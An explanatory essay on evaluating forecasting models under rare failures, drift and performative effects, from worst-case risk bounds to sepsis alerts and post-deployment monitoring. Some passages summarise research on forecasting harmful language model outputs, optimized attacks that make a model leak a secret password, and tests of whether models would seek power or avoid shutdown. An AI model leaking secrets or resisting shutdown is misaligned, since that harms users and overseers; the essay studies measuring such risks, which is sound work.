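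Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 days of demand forecasts from many regions. On 500 storm days the loss is 10. On 20 other days, a local festival coincides with a heat wave and the loss is 40. The loss model cannot distinguish these 20 days from 980 similar days with a loss of 1, so it predicts (20 × 40 + 980 × 1)/1,000 = 1.78 for all of them. On the remaining days the loss is 3 or less. At s = 0.002 the true worst-case risk is 40, but the search selects storm days and gives 10. At s = 0.05 the true risk is 11.2, and the search again gives 10.

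The correction in step 5 does not help, because it compares predicted and observed losses only on the selected days, which do not include the festival days. The confidence interval comes from the same days, so it can be narrow and still miss the true value. If the right share of days is selected, choosing the wrong ones can only make the risk estimate too low, which is more dangerous than making it too high. A sensible precaution is to check whether the largest individual losses that the loss model failed to predict have anything in common.

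Li and colleagues derive limits on the error that hold at any sample size. These limits include the misfit of the best available loss model, multiplied by 2/s. If that model's predictions are typically off by 0.1, this term alone is 4 at s = 0.05. One version, intended for complex loss models such as deep networks, also includes the term

(2/s) × CB × (2K log(2/δ)/n)^(1/4),

where B is the maximum loss, C is an unspecified constant, and the limit holds with probability at least 1 − 3δ. With 10,000 cases, five parts, s = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 10CB. Unless C is small, the limit exceeds the largest loss possible. The result shows that the estimate improves with more data, but not that 10,000 cases are enough.

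Their simulation gives some idea of how quickly the estimates converge. They constructed data in which the relation between inputs and outcomes reverses for the top 5% of one variable, then estimated the worst-case risk at s = 0.3 from samples of 1,000 to 256,000 cases, with 40 runs at each size. The estimates approached the true value of 0.647 as the samples grew. But at s = 0.3 the subsample is six times as large as the difficult group, so this test is easier than finding a small group of cases with high losses.

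### Extrapolating from the highest scores

The bound of 3 in 10,000 uses only the number of failures. An evaluator who also measures how close each case came to failure has more information, and may be able to predict failures that the sample doesn't contain. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models, which may answer a few hundred test queries safely and then receive billions of queries in use.

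A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a harmful answer on one occasion and a refusal on another. The elicitation probability p of a query is the probability that an answer to it shows the unwanted behavior. Jones and colleagues convert this into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. They assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line. This is a common pattern for extreme values in statistics. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set and extend it to the rarer queries that a larger deployment would include.

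Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. −log p then falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If this pattern continues, it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in rarity, so one query in 10,000 has a probability of at least 4.6%, and one in 100,000 has at least 13%. The evaluator would have predicted a serious weakness without seeing a query that reliably triggers it.

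Low probabilities also add up. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63%, although no single query looks dangerous.

For their main tests, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries asking for harmful information on each of 19 topics. They used 100 to 1,000 of these to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Their predictions were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, and were too low in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, was off by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude and was too low in 72% of cases.

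The line's predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude describe the same predictions, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A developer should expect most predictions to be useful but some to be badly wrong. When 900 queries were used to predict the result for 90,000, 86% of predictions were within a factor of ten.

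Most of these tests measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out harmful answers worded differently. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a telltale keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would, for example, seek power or avoid being shut down. The average error in the highest probability was 0.05 across these questions and 0.14 for the most important ones, where no evaluation prompt had made the unwanted answer more likely than not.

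All of this assumes that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues study only a change in the number of queries, and say that in practice users may adapt their queries to the model or use it in new settings. Their test deployments were at most 1,000 times the size of the evaluation set. They expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but have not tested it at that scale.

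Evaluators can instead search for failures by optimizing prompts until the model misbehaves. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search can find failures too rare to occur in practice and miss others that do. Importance sampling oversamples cases likely to cause failures, then reweights them to match the original distribution. It can measure rare failures accurately, but the evaluator must know where to look, and causing severe failures may itself be dangerous.

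### Making failures easier to predict

The line predicts well only if the highest evaluation scores resemble the highest deployment scores. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, divide the error into parts. One is noise from fitting the line to only ten scores. This noise usually makes the prediction too high, which may explain why Jones and colleagues' predictions were too low only a third of the time. Another part comes from curvature in the tail, which can make the prediction too high or too low. A third arises when the evaluation set lacks a rare kind of input that occurs in deployment. This makes the prediction too low, sometimes by a very large amount.

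Schwarzer and Niekum used real user prompts marked as toxic to predict the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The prediction understated the risk for all eleven language models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

Extrapolation can't recover information missing from the evaluation scores, so Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small set representing evaluation and a large set representing deployment. They then train the model to reduce the gap between the line fitted to the small set and the highest scores in the large set.

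In the main experiment, a small language model had to keep a password secret. Specially optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a small set of 44 prompts had about an 87% chance of containing none, while the large set of 891 usually had at least one. Training reduced the mean squared error from 3.08 to 0.070, or from a typical error of about 1.8 orders of magnitude to about 0.3. The average improvement was a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for either training the model simply to leak less or applying a statistical correction to the predictions.

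Other results were less striking. In a simulated navigation task with rare traps, the method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, while ordinary training for better performance reduced it by a factor of 15. Adding a statistical correction raised these factors to 52 for the method and 26 for ordinary training. On the toxic prompts, a version of the method that changed the model very little reduced the error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the prediction for 33 of 40 held-out sets of prompts.

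Training can improve a model's predictions while making the model less safe. In an early version of the password experiment, training reduced the squared error from 2.9 to 0.33 but raised the highest leak probability from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Schwarzer and Niekum prevented this in the main experiment by blocking the part of each training signal that would raise a score.

A model might also learn to leak the password later in its reply, where the score wouldn't detect it. To check for this, the researchers generated 8,064 longer replies from a larger model, using prompts that included the riskiest ones. The original model leaked the password in 388 replies and the trained model in none. If the replies were independent, the calculation for zero failures would give an upper bound of about 3.7 leaks per 10,000 replies to such prompts. They were not independent, so the true bound is looser.

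Schwarzer and Niekum also tested a shift between evaluation and deployment by drawing the small sets only from the mildest family of prompts and the large sets from the other families. This shift raised the squared error before training to 13.83, a typical error of 3.7 orders of magnitude. Training reduced it to 0.455, or about 0.7 orders. But they split the training prompts the same way, so the model had trained on samples from the deployment distribution they anticipated. They say the experiment therefore does not test an unforeseen shift.

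Even a small unforeseen shift can make the prediction wrong. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be arbitrarily close in both Kullback–Leibler divergence and Wasserstein distance and still have highest scores that differ by any amount in a large enough deployment. If one prompt in 100,000 is of a new kind, the distribution has hardly changed, but a million prompts will include about ten of that kind, and any of them could produce the worst failure.

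## Change over time, and forecasts that influence outcomes

The evaluation sample comes from the past, but the forecaster will be used on future days. A search for the worst-case subsample pools the past days, disregards their order and picks the worst ones, which treats the coming year as a selection of days that have already happened. This leaves out changes that come with time. It can also leave out the effects of the forecasts themselves, if nobody acted on them while the sample was being collected.

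### Drift, regime change and seasons

Conditions can also drift gradually. Suppose that households keep installing batteries, and that each month this adds 0.1 units to the demand forecaster's average error on ordinary days. With squared error, a bias of b adds b² to the loss, so the loss on ordinary days rises from 1 to 2.44 after one year and to 6.76 after two. If the drift began with the evaluation year, an evaluator who selected by date would find that losses on ordinary days were highest in the last month. This is a useful warning, but the search cannot find a higher loss for those days than they had at the end of the sample, and their loss keeps rising after that as the drift continues.

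A regime change is abrupt. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy et al., 2021), a letter to a medical journal, lists examples of both gradual and abrupt changes. The spread of statins made older models of heart disease inaccurate. A new set of diagnostic codes at a hospital can disrupt a model immediately. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu activity from web searches, missed the swine flu epidemic.

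Seasons recur, so a sample that covers several full years includes all of them. The evaluator can then select by season to estimate how a longer winter would affect the forecaster's risk. But if the sample runs only from April to September, the first winter is as new to the evaluator as a regime change. Longer records can also show that other seemingly new events recur, as when five years of data contain no earlier recession but fifty years do.

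### Runs of bad days

Even if every future day resembles a past one, the order of the days can matter. Suppose a grid operator has enough stored energy to cover a total shortfall of 30 units, and refilling the store takes a few weeks of good days. On each of ten bad days, demand exceeds the forecast by 5 units. If the bad days come a month apart, the store covers them all. If they come in a row, it is empty after six days, and the operator has to cut off customers on the other four. The squared error is 25 on each bad day in both cases, so the worst-case risk is the same.

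Forecast errors often persist from day to day because a cold spell or a holiday period lasts several days. If errors one day apart have a correlation of ρ, called the lag-one autocorrelation, then in the simplest model errors k days apart have a correlation of ρᵏ. With ρ = 0.9 and daily errors that have a standard deviation of 1, the total error over ten days has a standard deviation of 8.5, compared with 3.2 if the errors were independent.

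An evaluator can account for this by treating each ten-day stretch as a single case, with a loss that depends on the total shortfall, and then searching for the worst stretches instead of the worst days. But this makes the sample much smaller. Ten years contain 3,650 days but only 365 such stretches, and at s = 0.05 the subsample has about 18 of them.

### The effective sample size

Correlated errors also carry less information than their number suggests. For n errors with variance σ², the variance of their mean is approximately

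(σ²/n)(1 + 2ρ + 2ρ² + …) = (σ²/n)(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ).

Independent errors would give σ²/n, so the sample is worth as much as

n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

independent errors. For 3,650 daily errors with ρ = 0.9, this is 3,650 × 0.1/1.9, or about 192. If the errors have a standard deviation of 5, the 95% margin of error for their mean is ±0.71, not the ±0.16 that the number of days would suggest. Squared errors are usually less persistent. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the correlation between squared errors on successive days is 0.81, and the sample is worth about 383 independent days for estimating the average squared error.

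There is even less evidence about the worst days. At s = 0.05 the subsample contains about 180 of the 3,650 days, but most of them may come from one or two crises, such as a long freeze or a pandemic. A confidence interval that treats them as 180 independent cases will be far too narrow. The record may also contain no crisis. If crises occur at random once a decade on average, 37% of ten-year records will have none. After ten years without a crisis, the calculation used for rare failures gives a 95% upper bound on the crisis rate of 0.3 a year, or about one every three years.

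Correlation also undermines setting aside part of the sample at random, because neighboring days end up on both sides of the split. Subramanian (2026), in *Repeated-Measure Leakage, Distribution Shift, and Reliability under Partial Observation*, measured a similar effect in recordings of the forces under people's feet as they walked. When he divided short stretches of the recordings at random between training and testing, a recurrent network had a normalized squared error of 0.123. The error rose to 0.139 when he removed all overlap between the stretches, and to 0.196 when he tested only on people absent from the training data. These recordings concern fractions of a second, so the size of the effect need not carry over to demand forecasts, but the same remedy applies. An evaluator should set aside whole weeks or months, with a gap between them and the rest of the data.

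### Sepsis alerts in the spring of 2020

The start of the COVID-19 pandemic abruptly changed the conditions in which the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used model that warns hospital staff of sepsis, operated. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case.

| Week | Patients in the hospitals | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
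|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the first row and the fifth, the number of patients fell by 35% while the number of daily alerts rose by 43%. The University of Michigan switched off its alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalization, because nurses had said there were too many.

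These figures do not show that the alerts were wrong. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, and they point out that hospitals had canceled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. That explains only part of the rise, because even if none of the patients who stayed away would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts would have come from 14% of the remaining patients rather than 21%. The rest of the rise must come from new patients who were sicker or had symptoms that resembled sepsis. Finlayson and colleagues call the Michigan alerts spurious and say that the pandemic had fundamentally altered the relation between fevers and bacterial sepsis. They had direct knowledge of the decision, since one of them chaired the committee that made it, but their letter gives no accuracy figures either.

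A search of the hospitals' earlier records could have covered the change in the mix of patients. Patients with alerts became about 2.2 times as common, which s = 0.45 allows. But the search would have treated patients with a given fever as equally likely to have sepsis in January and April.

### Traffic on the edge of congestion

Other regimes recur often, so the evaluation data contain many examples of them, but an average can still hide them. In *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested three general-purpose forecasters on freeway speeds in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, using sensors at often-congested locations. They sorted the cases into those where traffic flowed freely throughout the forecast period (above 55 mph), those where it stayed congested throughout (below 25 mph), and transitions, which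 included everything else.

For Bay Area forecasts up to an hour ahead, the average error was about 3 mph overall but 11 mph in transitions. The models gave ranges that should have contained the actual speed 90% of the time. In transitions, the weakest model, Chronos-Bolt, had a coverage of only 55%, meaning that its ranges contained the actual speed 55% of the time. When traffic is about to break down, the speed will usually either stay near 65 mph or drop to about 15 mph. The models' ranges were centered between the two, at speeds that seldom last. Widening the ranges after recent misses therefore helped little, raising Bay Area coverage by 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points. Mixing in past speeds recorded by the same sensor under similar conditions raised Chronos-Bolt's coverage to 71%.

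Part of the shortfall arises because the researchers defined a transition by the speeds that followed, and so selected cases by outcome. If traffic has a 5% chance of breaking down, a correct 90% range can leave out the low speeds and so miss every breakdown. The study's simple lookup of each sensor's past speeds gives a rough way to allow for this. It covered about 82% of transitions, 8 points short of 90%, which suggests that perhaps 8 points of Chronos-Bolt's 35-point shortfall reflect the selection and the other 27 a real weakness. In Los Angeles, Moirai, the best of the three models, covered 80%, almost as much as the lookup.

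Traffic breaks down on many ordinary mornings, so an evaluator could have found much of this weakness by selecting data by sensor, hour and current speed. An evaluator could not have done the same with the sepsis records from before the pandemic.

*Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift* (Zhao, Liu and Prakash, 2025) tests one remedy for changes in the level and spread of a series and another for changes in how its inputs relate to its outcomes. A neural network called Crossformer had an average squared error of 3.71 on weekly cases of flu-like illness. Rescaling each stretch of data by its own mean and spread reduced the error to 0.82, and adding the paper's own method for changing relationships reduced it to 0.67. For exchange rates, the same two steps reduced the error from 0.82 to 0.48 and then to 0.47. Most of the error that the remedies removed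 therefore came from changes in level and spread, at least for a network that did not already correct for them. However, rescaling can make a forecaster more vulnerable to sensor faults, as it did in Windmann and colleagues' benchmark.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

All these changes would have happened whichever forecaster was in use, but other shifts happen because people act on the forecasts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. In the paper's example, a bank charges an applicant a high interest rate because a model forecasts a high risk of default, and the high rate makes default more likely.

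Let Q_f be the distribution of cases that arises when people use forecaster f. The performative risk is

R(f; Q_f) = E_{Q_f}[ℓ(f(X), Y)].

When forecasts influence outcomes, the forecaster determines both the forecasts and the distribution on which they are scored. A worst-case evaluation takes the highest loss over a fixed set of distributions. Replacing the forecaster changes the forecasts but not that set, even though the new forecaster would lead to a different distribution in deployment.

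Suppose 40% of patients with a certain profile will have a heart attack without treatment, and treatment lowers the rate to 10%. Doctors treat everyone with a forecast of at least 30%. Forecaster A gives these patients a 40% forecast, which is exactly right in the evaluation data, where nobody received the treatment. Forecaster B gives them a 20% forecast.

| | Forecaster A (40%) | Forecaster B (20%) |
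|---|---|---|
| Brier score if 40% have a heart attack | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Brier score if 10% have a heart attack | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Heart attack rate when doctors use it | 10% | 40% |
| Brier score when doctors use it | 0.18 | 0.28 |

When doctors start to use A, the event rate falls from 40% to 10%, so A's forecast of 40% is now 30 points too high. Its Brier score still improves, from 0.24 to 0.18, because rare events are easier to predict. But the best possible score falls further, from 0.24 to 0.09, so A's score goes from the best possible to twice the best possible.

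An evaluator who foresaw the treatment and compared both forecasters at a rate of 10% would choose B. But if B were used, the rate would not fall to 10%, because its forecasts are too low for doctors to treat anyone. Comparing the forecasters' worst cases over a set that includes both rates gives the correct ranking here, with 0.24 for A and 0.28 for B. Even so, A's worst case occurs at a heart attack rate that its own forecasts would prevent. A fair comparison has to evaluate each forecaster under the conditions its use would produce, which requires knowing how doctors would respond and how well the treatment works.

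### Retraining and accuracy

The usual response to a shift is to retrain the forecaster on new data. In the heart attack example, this starts a cycle. Retrained on data with a rate of 10%, the forecaster gives 10%, so doctors stop the treatment and the rate returns to 40%. The next version gives 40%, so doctors resume the treatment and the rate falls to 10% again. No forecast for these patients can come true, because any forecast of 30% or more leads to a rate of 10%, and any lower forecast leads to a rate of 40%.

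Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles down if outcomes respond mildly enough to the forecaster. Their condition is

ε < γ/β,

where ε is how far the distribution can move, in Wasserstein distance, for each unit of change in the forecaster's parameters. The constant γ is a lower limit on the curvature of the loss, and β limits how quickly its slope can change. The forecaster then reaches a stable point, where retraining on the outcomes it has produced would not change it.

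However, a stable forecaster need not have the lowest loss. Suppose the bank's forecast p leads to a default rate of 0.2 + 0.2p (a variant of a coin-toss example in the paper). Starting from a forecast of 20%, the bank sees a rate of 24%, retrains, sees 24.8%, and approaches 25%, where forecast and outcome agree and the Brier score is 0.1875. A forecast of about 17% leads to a default rate of 23% and a score of 0.183. The score is lower even though the forecast is wrong, because a lower forecast makes loans cheaper and defaults rarer, which makes outcomes easier to predict. Finding such a forecast in practice is difficult. According to *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022), all the methods available at the time relied on strong assumptions about how outcomes respond to forecasts.

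Accuracy is also not always desirable. In the heart attack example, a hospital could make its forecasts accurate on average by giving a random two-thirds of patients a forecast just under 30% and the rest exactly 30%. Doctors would then treat only the other third, and the overall rate would be (2/3) × 40% + (1/3) × 10% = 30%, as forecast. But many more patients would have heart attacks than under the inaccurate forecaster A. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves more generally that accurate prediction is always achievable, however predictions influence the data, but that the resulting predictions are often undesirable.

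### Accurate forecasts that harm patients

A forecaster can also lead to harmful decisions that preserve or improve its apparent accuracy. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer center that wants to give fewer patients radiotherapy at the end of life. The center decides to reserve the treatment for patients with the longest expected survival, which it predicts with a model based on tumor growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so they no longer receive radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumors respond better to it, so the center has withdrawn the treatment from the patients who would have benefited.

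A hypothetical example shows why the usual checks miss this. Suppose half of the patients have slow-growing tumors and a 70% chance of surviving six months, with or without radiotherapy. The other half have fast-growing tumors and a 40% chance with radiotherapy but 20% without. The model forecasts 70% for the first group and 40% for the second, which is right as long as everyone receives radiotherapy.

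| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumors treated |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who survive six months | 55% | 45% |
| AUROC | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Brier score | 0.225 | 0.205 |

Under the new policy, one in ten patients dies within six months who would otherwise have survived, while both measures of the forecaster improve. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises when doctors use it to decide on treatment. They prove that some models are both self-fulfilling and harmful, and in their simulations the AUROC of such models could rise by more than 0.1. The harm didn't depend on large differences between patients in how well the treatment worked.

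Their proof covers a simple setting, in which patients differ in one yes-or-no feature and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. It shows that this kind of harm can occur under ordinary conditions, but not how often it does. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar danger for ECMO, a machine that does the work of the lungs. If doctors refuse it to patients with a forecast survival below 10%, those patients may die more often, and nobody will notice if better machines could now save them.

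Comparing forecasts with event rates would reveal the change at the cancer center, because the model forecasts 40% survival for patients of whom only 20% survive. But the heart attack forecasts also stopped matching event rates, and those patients benefited. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if forecasts match event rates both before and after deployment, using the model either changed no one's treatment or changed it only where treatment made no difference. In their setting, a useful medical forecaster should therefore produce a mismatch, but a harmful one can too.

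### Monitoring after deployment

The main response to these problems is to keep checking the forecaster while it is in use. This makes it possible to detect and respond to shifts that nobody anticipated and that no worst-case set included.

Inputs and forecasts can be monitored before outcomes are known. The number of sepsis alerts was clearly rising two weeks after the first COVID-19 cases, before anyone could have established how many alerts were correct. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* reports that existing tools can detect clinically relevant shifts in retinal images in simulation, and recommends testing them on shifts that a deployed system has encountered. *Enhancing Forecasting Accuracy in Dynamic Environments via PELT-Driven Drift Detection* (2025) describes retraining a forecaster when the distribution of its inputs changes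 abruptly. Neither approach would detect the effect of home batteries if they changed demand while the weather stayed the same. A model's own confidence is also an unreliable guide. When Subramanian hid half of each walking record, one network's error more than tripled while its measured uncertainty fell by half.

Outcomes give more direct evidence, but they arrive late. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) uses a forecaster of hospital readmission within 30 days as its motivating example. Suppose such a forecaster gives a group of patients a 10% forecast, the hospital discharges ten of them a day, and their true rate rises to 13%. An ordinary statistical test needs outcomes from about 840 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Discharging that many takes 84 days, and the last outcomes arrive 30 days later. By then the hospital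 has given the outdated forecast to 1,140 patients. Outcomes for demand forecasts arrive within a day, but if the errors have an autocorrelation of 0.9, a month of them provides about as much information as two independent errors.

A change in the average error is also hard to interpret. *Beyond Model Ranking* (2025) shows that the errors of two forecasters rose together when a series became less predictable, so a higher loss may mean that the task has become harder. Comparison with a simple baseline forecast helps to show whether the task has become harder or the forecaster has become worse. *TRIAGE* warns that even a steady average can conceal a decline within a vulnerable group.

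Interventions distort the evidence further. In the heart attack example, 10% of patients with a 40% forecast have a heart attack. Their untreated risk may still be 40%, with treatment preventing three-quarters of heart attacks, or it may have fallen to 20%, with treatment preventing half. The outcomes of treated patients are the same either way, but the forecast is right in the first case and double the untreated risk in the second. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* points out that this bias grows as a model gets better at preventing the outcomes it predicts.

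Monitoring only untreated patients avoids the effect of treatment, but most of these patients had low forecasts, which *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) warns can cause false alarms. To correct for this, an analyst can give more weight to the few untreated patients with high forecasts. If doctors leave one in twenty patients with high forecasts untreated, each untreated one receives a weight of 20. The correction fails if doctors had unrecorded reasons for not treating those patients, and it is impossible if doctors treat everyone with a high forecast.

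The hospital could instead withhold the forecast from patients chosen at random. To detect a rise in the untreated risk of heart attack from 40% to 50%, it would need about 190 patients who went untreated because they had no forecast. At least 57 of them would have a heart attack that treatment could have prevented. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* raises this ethical objection to withholding forecasts, which becomes stronger once the forecaster is part of standard care.

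Evaluators can run some checks before anyone acts on a forecast. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a test for performative effects that practitioners can run while still labeling the data. Finlayson and colleagues suggest running a model silently at a new hospital, so that staff don't see its forecasts. Because the forecasts then can't influence outcomes, a silent run reveals shifts unrelated to the forecaster, but it can't show what will happen when doctors start to use the model.

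To find that out, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomized trial, in which doctors are randomly assigned to receive the forecasts or not. Comparing their patients' outcomes shows whether the forecaster helps, even if it becomes less accurate because doctors act on its forecasts and prevent the predicted outcomes. Comparing the same hospital before and after deployment is cheaper, but other policies may have changed in the meantime. The trial takes time, and drift can make its result outdated as well, because the result applies to the treatments and patients of that period.
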